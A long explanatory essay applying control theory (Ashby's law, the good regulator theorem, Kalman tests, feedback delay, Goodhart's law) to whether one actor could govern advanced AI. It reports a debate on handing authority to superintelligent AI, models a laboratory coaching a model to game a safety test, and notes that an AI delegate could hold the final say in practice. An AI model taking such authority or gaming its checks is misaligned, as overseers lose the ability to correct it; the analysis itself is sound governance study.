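# Whether a single actor can govern advanced AI

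## What it means for one actor to govern advanced AI

Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and the stronger ones their developers expect to build next. Nobody has the final say over it. A handful of companies build the leading systems, governments regulate some of what those companies do, and millions of people and firms decide how to use them. One proposed answer to the dangers of this arrangement is to give a single actor the final say over how people build and use advanced AI. This single decision-maker could be a company, a state, an international body or an AI system.

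The idea appeals to people largely because AI companies are racing each other. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, describe a company that sees the danger of moving too fast but keeps going because it expects its competitor not to slow down. Every firm can believe it is acting responsibly even when the race as a whole is reckless. An authority over all of them could order a pause that binds every firm, and could recall a system everywhere at once if it proved dangerous.

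The same reach frightens people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) observed in *What is a Singleton?* that when one state among many adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and reformers can use its neighbours as a working model. A world authority that goes wrong has no neighbours to overtake it, take in its people or serve as a model, so its mistakes affect everyone.

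### Four candidates

A leading developer could reach this position without anyone choosing it. Ajeya Cotra (2026) noted in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top AI companies were within a few months of one another in June 2026. She worries about what happens if AI systems speed up AI research. A three-month lead is small when progress is slow, but if each month brings far more progress than the last, the same lead can put the leader's system far ahead of its rivals' systems. The police and the army might then depend on the company's AI for protection against that same AI. Alternatively, the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra states that these outcomes depend on how sharply research accelerates. If the acceleration is mild, the leader stays only a few months ahead.

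A national project is the candidate that people most often advocate. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman classes AI as a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of "oligarchs". Adam Thierer had already responded to similar proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management. A state has courts, police and taxes, which a company lacks, but its authority stops at the border. Unless it could also stop projects abroad, a national project would be the single actor only within its own country and would still face competitors elsewhere.

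An international body would cover more countries than a single government. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told CBS in September 2026 that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reproduces the interview, in which he preferred some form of joint governance by democratically elected governments and expected it to take years. Such a body counts as one actor only to the extent that its members treat its decisions as final. A body limited to democracies would also exclude China, which has a large AI industry.

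The remaining candidate is an AI system. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in November, from unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems (those far more capable than any person) and think that in many cases it should. They compare this to self-driving cars, where insisting on a human driver looks irrational once statistics show that the machine is safer. Amodei rejected the idea the same day, and *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to attribute it to him. In his full reply, reprinted in *Being Against Handoverism*, he distinguishes governing a society from automating particular tasks such as driving or drug design, and adds that there should be no "single decision-maker" on the hard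 cases of automation. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave the expectation of a handover its name in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He told Mills that the view is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects a handover welcomes it.

The car analogy is weaker than it looks because governing includes choosing goals. A crash record can show that a machine drives better than a person because everyone agrees that crashes are bad, but there is no equivalent record for choosing goals.

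Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could each qualify. Even a moral code that spread everywhere would qualify if its followers enforced it on one another and it coordinated behaviour across the whole world.

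A single actor governing advanced AI need not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. An international agency with the final say over which AI systems may run, but no say over taxes or borders, would not be one. Bostrom also defines a singleton as having effective control, so his definition cannot settle the disputed question of whether any actor could have such control over advanced AI.

### Three claims that people run together

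A common reaction to the idea of a single actor governing advanced AI is "Nobody could run a thing like that", which can mean at least three things. It may mean that the actor cannot fully understand the system it is supposed to govern, that it cannot keep the system where it wants it, or that nobody could correct the actor in time if it wanted the wrong thing.

An actor can sometimes control something without understanding it. A household thermostat keeps a room warm without a forecast or a theory of the weather. It cannot distinguish a cold front from an open window, but it compares the temperature with the setting and switches the heating on if the reading is low. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is therefore right to say only that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" when it argues for limits on how far superintelligence surpasses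 people.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, also use a thermostat, set to keep an office within two degrees of 20 °C. They describe two ways it can fail that better weather forecasting would not fix. The heater may be too weak for a blizzard, which is a simple case of what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called a lack of requisite variety, or the thermometer may take only one reading a year.

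The thermostat example has limits, because the thermostat's designer knew that heaters warm rooms and could detect every important disturbance with a single temperature reading. Control therefore requires some understanding of the system, though not full understanding. For advanced AI, someone would first have to find which measurements reveal the important disturbances.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that lockdowns and border closures work best at the start of an epidemic, when officials know least about the disease. They think AI may be similar, in that intervention may no longer work by the time anyone properly understands what a system can do and what its effects will be. If they are right, a regulator that waits for that understanding will sometimes lose control. Acting early will sometimes lead it to make mistakes, so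 it matters more whether anyone can correct the regulator.

Correction is a different problem from control. If someone sets the thermostat to 35 °C, it holds that temperature as reliably as it held 20, and the room becomes unbearable even though every component works. This is a goal error, which means the regulator's target is wrong, not that the regulator fails to reach it. Someone outside the system has to notice the heat and turn the dial down.

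If nobody can correct a governing actor's mistakes, giving it more control makes them worse. An actor with excellent control could also be the hardest to correct, because it leaves other people less room to act than a clumsy one does. Bostrom raises the possibility that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology would be perpetually stable, because it could stop any internal challenge from forming.

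### The vocabulary of control

In control theory, a regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep chosen quantities within bounds. Government agencies, company boards and boiler controls can all be regulators.

| Term | A heated room | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Thermostat and heater | The actor with the final say |
| Governed system | The room | AI systems with their developers, users and surroundings |
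| Goal | 20 °C, give or take two degrees | For example, no system above an agreed capability without tested safeguards |
| Disturbance | A cold front, an open window | A stolen model, a cheaper training method, a secret project |
| Feedback | The next thermometer reading | Test results, incident reports, inspections |
| Outer loop | The person who resets the dial | Courts, voters or treaty partners with the power to change the actor's aim |

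Chin and colleagues describe the regulator's work as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, in which each round of sensing also picks up the effects of the last intervention. They define control more broadly than engineers do, counting an actor as in control if it can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, an actor that can't revise a bad goal has already lost part of its control. The narrower engineering definition is more useful for distinguishing control from correction.

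The feedback in the table is corrective, since a low reading turns the heater on. Feedback can also reinforce a change. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, prices move, and the new prices feed into the next prediction. Similar feedback could affect a regulator's own instruments, because developers increasingly use AI models to test the safety of other AI models, and an error in the tester may pass into the systems it approves.

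Whether a regulator can rely on a simple loop depends on what it governs. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system complex if it is "made up of a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". Someone who knows the parts and the laws by which they interact still cannot easily work out how the whole will behave. A church clock also has many parts, but it is merely complicated, because a clockmaker who knows them all can predict what the clock will do.

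Simon argued, however, that complex systems usually consist of subsystems, each made of smaller subsystems. He explained why with a parable of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who must often stop work to answer the phone. Each builds watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of those, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts (0.99 to the power of 1,000), while Hora finishes about nine in ten of his units. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch.

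Stable subsystems help a would-be governor, who can treat each one as a unit and ignore how it works inside. It is an open question how far this works for AI. Thousands of products may rest on one underlying model. A fault in that model would then turn up in all of them, so the products would be less separate than they look.

Advanced AI is also a socio-technical system, in which people, institutions and machines affect one another's behavior. Kolt and colleagues note that commercial incentives may lead a company to release a system into high-stakes use without enough safeguards, so the danger comes from the company and the software together. Unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, companies read the rules, guess at the next ones and adjust their business accordingly.

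Some theorists conclude that control is the wrong idea for societies. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec's view that an outsider can disturb a social system but never command it. They reply that the gentler methods Watson and Brezovec recommend, such as watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, are very close to control. For example, a delivery company can get most parcels delivered by setting its drivers' routes and paying them bonuses. The reply answers the claim that nobody can steer people at all, but it leaves open how precisely anyone can steer them.

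### Setting bounds or directing outcomes

"Governing" advanced AI could mean keeping a few quantities within bounds and leaving everything else alone. OpenAI's proposal takes this approach by requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It would judge capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The test for the first threshold would centre on whether people can still monitor what the model does. Bostrom's singleton can also govern this way. He imagines a machine that enforces certain background conditions, such as basic security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life.

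Governing could also mean directing outcomes in detail, including which systems get built, for what purpose and for whose benefit. Mills takes an example from a 2024 essay by Amodei, which describes a possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Directing outcomes this way requires knowing an enormous amount about particular people's lives. The economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning on the grounds that the relevant facts are scattered among the people concerned. His objection is much stronger against directing outcomes than against setting bounds.

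Keeping AI within bounds is also difficult. Perplexity is only a proxy for danger, and a model could stay under the limit and still do harm in a use that nobody had tested. OpenAI concedes that applying the standards will take judgement, and a regulator that has to judge many cases drifts towards directing. Some breaches are also irreversible, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thieves have copied it, whereas a room that reaches 25 °C will cool down again.

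A single actor may therefore be able to do one of the two jobs but not the other, and enforcing bounds may not always be the easier one. One authority might keep every developer below an agreed threshold but be hopeless at deciding what the rest of society should do with AI. A government might run its own laboratories in close detail but fail to enforce a worldwide limit, because one laboratory abroad could break it.

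## What control theory demands of a regulator

One argument against a single governor for AI starts from Ashby's law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions something has, so a heater with three settings has a variety of three. Ashby proved a more conditional result than the popular form of the law, which requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. The popular form would rule out a single governor, because AI and the society that uses it can surely go wrong in more ways than one authority has responses.

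### A table of disturbances and responses

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) derives the law of requisite variety from a game between two players, D (the disturbances) and R (the regulator). D moves first, and R sees the move and replies. A table, which represents the world, fixes the outcome for each pair of moves. R tries to force the outcome it wants but cannot change the table.

The heated room example can be shown as a table. Suppose twelve possible cold spells would leave the room between 1 and 12 degrees below its target if the heater stayed off. The heater has three settings, which add 0, 4 or 8 degrees. Each cell shows how far below target the room ends up (a minus sign means it is too warm), and bold marks the regulator's choice.

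| Cold spell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off (+0) | **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Low (+4) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| High (+8) | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | **1** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

The room ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees below target, so the twelve disturbances produce only four outcomes. No other choice of heater settings gives fewer. No setting gives the same outcome for two cold spells, so with three settings each outcome appears at most three times in the table, and twelve cold spells need at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. By the same reasoning, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Holding this room at one temperature would take at least twelve settings.

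Ashby's proof assumes that different disturbances produce different outcomes whenever the regulator's response is the same. He imposed this condition because regulation is easier without it.

He usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction, so the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the room has 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits left over, which is four outcomes. A more general version uses entropy, the information theorist Claude Shannon's measure of average uncertainty, which accounts for how often each event occurs. If E is the outcome, H(E) is at least H(D) − H(R). A regulator that responds partly at random cannot reach that minimum, because only the variety in its responses that tracks the disturbances helps. Entropy is an awkward measure for dangerous technology,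 though, because a very rare catastrophe adds almost nothing to it, so a regulator could bring the entropy of outcomes close to zero and still have no response to the event people fear most.

Ashby also worked out that when the condition fails, and an outcome can appear up to k times under the same response, the minimum falls from r/c to r/(kc). If insulation made four different cold spells have the same effect on the room, three settings might be enough to hold a single temperature. Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell blunts many kinds of blow without any response, with a fencer without armour, who has to parry each thrust.

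Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a buffering term to the law for this passive protection and concludes that the popular form does not hold in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in an environment full of different threats with only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. Ashby would have accepted part of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", since it concerns which arrangements are possible in a table of disturbances, responses and outcomes, and that experiments can only supply the tables. Nobody has such a table for advanced AI, so a claim that AI has too much variety for one governor is a guess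 about what the table would contain, in particular how many different dangers the same response would deal with.

Under the law, a regulator's capacity to receive and transmit information also limits its control. Ashby gives the example of a railway signalman in fog, who knows about the fog but cannot tell where his trains are. The basic game also assumes that the regulator can respond before the outcome starts to take shape. If it cannot, the delay itself does damage. The data-rate theorem sets the minimum rate of information flow needed to stabilise a system that is unstable without control.

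### Whether a regulator needs a model

A thermostat responds to errors in temperature, so it does nothing until the room has begun to cool. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, call this kind of regulation "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some error has to occur before the regulator can act. A regulator can instead sense the cause of the error. When ice-cold air blows over a cow, its skin detects the cold and its brain warms up without cooling first. An AI regulator that relies on incident reports is like the thermostat, because it learns about a danger after harm has occurred. Testing models before release is closer to the cow's method, if the tests look for the right danger.

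A regulator needs some way of getting from a cause to a suitable response. Conant and Ashby's title has become a slogan for the view that this requires a model. Their proof takes the probabilities of the system's events as fixed and counts a regulator as optimal if its outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answered the same event with two responses that led to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the distribution more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. It can therefore vary its response to an event only among responses with the same outcome. Removing all but one of these responses doesn't change the outcomes, and it leaves a rule that assigns one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model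 of the system.

This is a weak sense of "model". The rule may assign the same response to every event, so a switch stuck in one position counts as a model if that position is best for every event. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call those "unnecessarily complex". The alignment researcher johnswentworth (2023) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof makes an optimal, noise-free regulator equivalent to one that works out the state of the system and then acts on it. The proof does not show that the regulator works out the state internally. His modified theorem gives a condition under which it would have to.

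The definition of success also doesn't account for errors in the goal. A thermostat that holds the room constantly at the wrong temperature still produces outcomes with zero entropy, so it counts as successful. In his book, Ashby likewise assumes that someone outside the system has already chosen the goal.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement that needs fewer assumptions. They call an agent a good regulator if there are starting states from which the agent and its environment never leave an acceptable region, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that update consistently as readings arrive. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent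 model. Another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and they say it is not obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

Control engineers have a more specific result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. They proved for linear systems that a controller working from the error, the gap between the target and the actual value, can remove a persistent disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the system's parameters shift slightly, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Suppose a steady draught draws 2 kilowatts of heat from a room, and the heater supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree the room is below its target temperature. Ignoring other losses, the room settles two degrees too cold, because only then does the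 heater supply 2 kilowatts. A heater that keeps raising its output until the room reaches the target, and then holds that output, leaves no shortfall. Its stored output stays constant, as the draught does, and in this sense it contains a model of the draught. For a disturbance that rises and falls daily, the controller needs an oscillator with the same period.

The internal model principle requires a regulator to contain a model of the disturbance only if it must eliminate lasting error. If a room can stay two degrees too cold, a heater without such a model is enough. As with the law of requisite variety, a looser goal places fewer requirements on the regulator. Disturbances to AI governance, such as a new training method, also have no known generating process that a regulator could copy.

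Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it manipulates. This may well be true of anyone governing AI, because a governor facing new situations has to predict the effects of its actions. But Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof doesn't establish this, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) also objects that the theorem relies on premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". A critic who wants to show that a single actor would have to understand AI in depth therefore needs other evidence.

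### Variables that a regulator cannot see or move

Two other properties from control theory distinguish more directly between understanding a system and controlling it. A system is observable if a regulator can work out its full state from a series of measurements, and controllable if the regulator can bring it to any state by a series of actions. Rudolf Kalman introduced a test for each around 1960.

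Let x₁ be the computing power that licensed laboratories use to train AI, and x₂ the computing power of secret projects. A regulator measures x₁ and can add an amount u to it or take an amount away. From one period to the next:

x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + u

x₂ becomes 1.2x₂

The test for controllability compares the immediate effect of a one-unit push on the system with its effect one period later. These are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), both along the x₁ axis, so no combination of pushes affects x₂. The test for observability compares the weights of the present values of x₁ and x₂ in the current reading with their weights in the next one. These are also (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so the readings give no information about x₂. Meanwhile the secret projects grow by 20 per cent a period and are about six times as large after ten periods.

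Now suppose that secret projects compete for the same chips, so that x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ − 0.1x₂ + u. The weights in the next reading are (0.5, −0.1), which point in a new direction, so the regulator can calculate x₂, the size of the secret projects, exactly from two readings. But it still can't change x₂, and the projects keep growing.

Suppose instead that the secret projects copy the licensed laboratories, so that x₂ becomes 1.2x₂ + 0.1x₁, while x₁ follows its original rule. A push now leads to (1, 0) and then (0.5, 0.1), so the regulator can steer the secret projects through the licensed ones. But it no longer has any readings from which to work out which way to steer. A regulator can therefore have either of the two abilities without the other, even in a system with only two variables.

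Kalman's test gives only a yes or no answer. If the strength of the copying link were 0.0001, the system would still pass, but the regulator would need pushes a thousand times as large to have the same effect. The test also requires the system's equations, which nobody has for AI and society.

*Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) gives a method for finding the smallest number of "driver nodes" in a network, the parts that an outside controller must push directly to bring the whole network to any chosen state. The method needs only a map of which parts influence which others, not the exact equations. If an agency influences ten firms that do not influence one another, the method gives ten driver nodes, the agency and nine of the firms, because a signal from the agency moves all the firms in fixed proportion and cannot steer them separately. Liu and colleagues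 calculated that gene-regulation networks need about 80 per cent of their nodes driven, while several social networks need very few.

Both numbers assume that the nodes have no dynamics of their own. Cowan and colleagues (2012) replied in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* that real nodes usually do. For example, their activity fades without outside input. If each of the ten firms reverts to its old habits at its own rate, a well-timed sequence of signals through the agency can in principle bring each firm to a different state, so one input is enough. Cowan and colleagues argued that almost any real network would pass the test with a single input, and that it matters more whether a network is almost uncontrollable, as when a very weak link leaves little room for manoeuvre.

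The same agency could need ten inputs or one to control the same firms, and that gap is too wide to support a conclusion about AI. Both papers also use "control" to mean the power to put every node in any state. A governor that only wants to keep firms below a capability threshold needs far less power.

### Control theory in recent work on AI

Chin and colleagues use these ideas to build a conceptual framework that distinguishes intrinsic variety, everything a system could do, from effective variety, what it will actually do given how it makes decisions. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard has little effective variety if its settings never let it run at full power. On their reading, Ashby's law applies to effective variety. A national agency might have the legal power to shut down any AI model but never use it on one that hospitals and banks depend on.

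They also argue that no entity can have "absolute control", since no goal is certain, no control loop is perfect, no system has a response to everything, and large systems hand some power to their parts. These limits apply to a treaty among fifty states or a competitive market as much as to one authority, so they do not establish that a single actor would do worse than the alternatives.

*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) offers the most detailed design. It treats society and its AI systems together as the system to be controlled. Monitoring supplies the measurements, changes to software and working practices are the control actions, and governing institutions act as a supervisory controller with final authority over high-impact decisions. Some of the requirements are precise. A hospital system that decides which patients to see first must miss sick patients at rates that differ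 by no more than a set amount between any two groups, and must pass uncertain cases to a person. But the equations cover only the software. For the surrounding society, Basir recommends simulations and maps of plausible effects, and says these need not be fully predictive. Case studies in medicine, driving and public services illustrate the design, but they don't show that a society governed this way would stay within its bounds.

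In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) calls for using formal control theory in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He divides the field into ten layers, from physical hardware up to society, and gives a toy model of two of them. In one layer, a developer adjusts an AI model's n internal parameters. In the other, a safety score equals a fixed weighted sum of those parameters plus noise, and the developer tries to keep the score near a target.

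In this toy model, Kalman's test shows that an outside inspector who sees only scores can learn just one number, a weighted sum of the AI model's n parameters, however long the inspection lasts. This is because the parameters change only through noise and the developer's adjustments, so every later score depends on the same weighted sum. That number is enough only if the score captures everything that matters. Perrier's linear equations are a deliberate simplification, and he describes the real training layers as high-dimensional and only partly observable.

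*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives a practical case of the inspector's problem. One AI agent is permitted to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is permitted to send messages to a trading desk. If there was a breach, it consisted in information passing from the first agent to the second. A log of permitted actions doesn't record that, and more logging of the same kind would not help. Janssen also uses Ashby's law to argue that a single audit is the wrong tool for a fleet of agents that keep choosing new courses of action, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

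None of the four papers proves a limit on who can govern AI. Chin and colleagues analyse concepts, Basir proposes a design, and Perrier models a small part of the problem. Janssen comes closest to a proof, but his argument establishes only what a record must contain before anyone can base certain findings on it.

### Does the law rule out a single governor?

The law of requisite variety sets no condition on the number of decision-makers. If an agency with three responses coordinates with one that has four, they have twelve joint responses, as many as a single agency with twelve. If they do not coordinate, some of their actions may cancel out. The law would count against a single governor only if one actor had to have fewer useful responses than several, or had to face more disturbances.

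A governor can also choose a goal that needs less variety. If the people in the heated room are content with anything up to four degrees below target, three settings are enough for all twelve cold spells. In one of Ashby's puzzles, a butler does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. The first drinks only sherry or wine, the second only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler finds whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar. He can please whoever comes, because sherry suits the first and third guests and gin suits the second.

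A regulator with a coarse goal therefore needs only enough different responses to have an acceptable one for every disturbance. For AI, that could still be a large number. The goal "No system above an agreed capability without tested safeguards" sorts outcomes into only two kinds, but a stolen model, a secret project and a cheaper training method can each lead to a breach, and each would need a different remedy. The governor must also recognise which of them it is facing.

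Rules can reduce the number of disturbances a regulator faces. Halving that number lowers the minimum number of outcomes as much as doubling the number of responses. For example, a government that allowed the largest training runs only in registered data centres would have fewer places to inspect and fewer arrangements to understand. But a rule also gives people a reason to look for ways round it, and each new one they find adds a disturbance. Rules also restrict the people who deal with problems on the spot. Chin and colleagues argue that forcing subordinates into line usually reduces their capacity to respond to the unexpected. A firm that controls its researchers too tightly may lose the results it hired them to produce.

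AI could add to the governor's variety by reading more code, logs and reports than any staff of human inspectors, so a limit based on how much officials can read today may not last. But developers and thieves would have similar tools, so the disturbances would multiply too. The entropy form of the law also counts only responses that track the disturbance, so running ten thousand copies of an inspector does not help against a kind of deception that they all miss.

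The original argument still applies, but only to one kind of centre. If every decision has to pass through one office, the amount of information that office can take in and send out limits how well it can regulate. Like Hayek's objection to planning, this is a much stronger argument against directing outcomes in detail than against enforcing a few bounds.

### A centre that delegates

The British management theorist Stafford Beer built his viable system model on Ashby's law. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972) he divided an organisation into operating units and four functions that hold them together. One function keeps the units from interfering with each other, another allocates resources and checks performance, a third monitors the outside world and looks ahead, and the last sets overall policy. Each operating unit repeats this structure on a smaller scale, as do the units within it. Units handle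 most disturbances where they arise, so these never reach the top. Beer tried to apply the model to Chile's economy in Project Cybersyn.

The heated room shows why delegation works. Suppose three technicians replace the three heater settings. One can add 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees, the next 5 to 8 and the last 9 to 12. The centre now only has to recognise whether a cold spell is mild, moderate or severe and call the right technician, who chooses the exact amount. Together the technicians have twelve responses and can cancel every cold spell completely, although the centre distinguishes only three kinds.

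The technicians also have choices that the centre does not supervise. In the trade-off that Chin and colleagues describe, discretion lets a subordinate handle more kinds of trouble but also gives them more ways to depart from the centre's goal. In AI governance, the subordinates might be national agencies, inspectors inside companies or automated monitors. Each could be negligent or come to share the interests of the developers it inspects.

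A centre that delegates can still be a single actor, just as a state still has one government when its ministers leave factory inspections to others. To keep the final say, the centre must be able to overrule its delegates, replace them and take back the powers it has given them. If the delegates can refuse and the centre has no remedy, there are several authorities with overlapping powers, whatever their constitutional titles.

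The harder case is a centre that has every legal power over its delegates but no independent knowledge of what they do. The distinction between intrinsic and effective variety also applies to authority. Such a centre could overrule any delegate but will not, because it never learns when it should. Beer's answer was to have the centre make occasional direct checks inside the units instead of relying only on their reports. Those checks are easiest to picture when the delegates are people in offices. If the delegate is an AI system whose work no official can assess, the AI system has the final say in practice, even though the centre formally keeps it.

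## Whether a mistaken goal can be corrected in time

Ordinary feedback shrinks the gap between the result and the goal, but it cannot reveal that the goal is wrong. If someone set a room's thermostat to 35 °C by mistake, a better thermometer and a stronger heater would only hold the room at 35 °C more precisely.

Correcting a mistaken goal requires an outer loop, a second feedback process in which someone compares what the regulator achieves with what people wanted from it and changes the goal if the two differ. Chin and colleagues write that a group can lose the ability to do this because its members cannot come together to choose a new goal, or because they give up after the first one fails.

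An outer loop can also make a system unstable. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, rank AI agents inside control systems by how much they may change while running. An agent at the lowest level follows a fixed policy, while one at the highest revises its own objectives, after a delay to work out the new ones. Engineers know how to keep a system stable when it adapts slowly, switches between controllers or responds late. Eslami and Yu argue that combining these behaviors can cause instability even if each would be safe alone. A governor that changed its goal every few months might therefore do worse than one that kept a mediocre goal for years.

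A single actor that reviews its own aims both pursues a goal and decides whether to revise it. It can notice that a policy has had effects it dislikes, but if it is mistaken about what matters, it will make the same mistake when it reviews its aims.

### How a measured target parts from what people wanted

A regulator usually works towards something it can measure, which is only a proxy for what people want. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target.

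Suppose an agency wants safer AI models and rewards laboratories for points on a safety test. Each month, a laboratory can either fix a fault or coach its model to pass the test. Fixing the biggest fault adds 6 points, and fixing the next four adds 5, 4, 2 and 1. Each fix raises real safety by as much as it raises the score. A month of coaching always adds 3 points but lowers real safety by 1, because it hides faults that engineers would otherwise have found. The laboratory chooses whichever adds more points.

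| Months of effort | Test score | Real safety |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 24 | 12 |
| 12 | 42 | 6 |
| 18 | 60 | 0 |

For three months the score tracks safety perfectly, so an agency that checked its test then would find nothing wrong. Then the laboratory runs out of fixes worth more than 3 points and turns to coaching. The score keeps rising while safety falls back to where it started. The model would have been safer if the agency had applied less pressure and the laboratory had stopped after three months.

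Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised a language model's answers to score highly with an automated judge, which imperfectly imitated a second judge that stood in for human preferences. As they optimised harder, the first judge's scores kept rising, but the second judge's scores rose and then fell.

An actor with excellent control optimises strongly, so it would reach the bottom of the table sooner than a clumsy one, while its own figures would show only success. The outer loop therefore needs a measure that the regulator is not already optimising, such as the number of people AI systems have harmed. Such figures tend to arrive late, and Chin and colleagues include lagging indicators among the ways an actor's sensing can fail.

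### How much delay a correction can tolerate

Feedback delay is the time from an error arising to a correction taking effect, including detection, decision and execution. Control theory gives exact limits on it for simple systems. Let x be the size of the error, τ the delay and k the strength of the correction, meaning the rate at which it removes the error it sees:

x′(t) = −k x(t − τ)

The regulator responds to the error as it was τ ago. Any positive k would shrink the error if there were no delay, but with a delay the regulator keeps pushing after the error has gone, overshoots, and then has to correct in the other direction. These swings die out only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly π/2 they continue forever, and each full swing takes four times as long as the delay. If the delay is six months, k must stay below about 0.26 per month, and a stronger response than that makes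 the swings grow.

This equation describes an error that stays the same size if nobody acts, so a regulator that acts gently enough can correct it despite any delay. An error that shrinks on its own is even easier to handle. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) notes that the tolerable delay for an already stable system is infinite, because a controller that does nothing will succeed.

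Delay sets a hard limit when the error feeds on itself. If it grows at rate a, the equation becomes:

x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − τ)

Now k must exceed a, or the error will outgrow the correction, but k must also be low enough to avoid growing oscillations. At the edge of stability, the error oscillates with constant amplitude at some frequency ω. Substituting this into the equation gives a = k cos(ωτ) and ω = k sin(ωτ). Dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/a, which has a solution with ωτ between 0 and π/2 only if aτ is below 1. Once aτ reaches 1, no value of k meets both conditions.

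If an error doubles every four months, its growth rate is a = ln 2 / 4, or 0.173 a month, so the total delay has to be shorter than 1/0.173, or about 5.8 months. An agency that needs three months to notice the error, two to decide and one to act is about a week too slow. If it saves a month, it can succeed, but only with k between 0.173 and 0.214 a month. With a total delay of two months, any k from 0.173 to about 0.68 would work. The agency's margin for misjudging k therefore shrinks well before the delay reaches its limit.

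### What a better controller gains and loses

If a regulator responds to how fast an old error was changing as well as to its size, the longest delay it can tolerate doubles, to about 11.5 months in this example. If it also has an exact model of how the error grows and a record of its own recent actions, it can in principle calculate the current error and correct that, however long the delay.

Delay also makes the regulator depend on its model of how errors grow. Suppose readings arrive a year late and the model assumes that an error doubles every four months. The regulator will then correct for an error eight times as large as the last reading. If the error actually doubles every three months, it has grown sixteenfold and the correction is half the size it should be. If it doubles every six months, it has grown fourfold and the correction is twice the size it should be.

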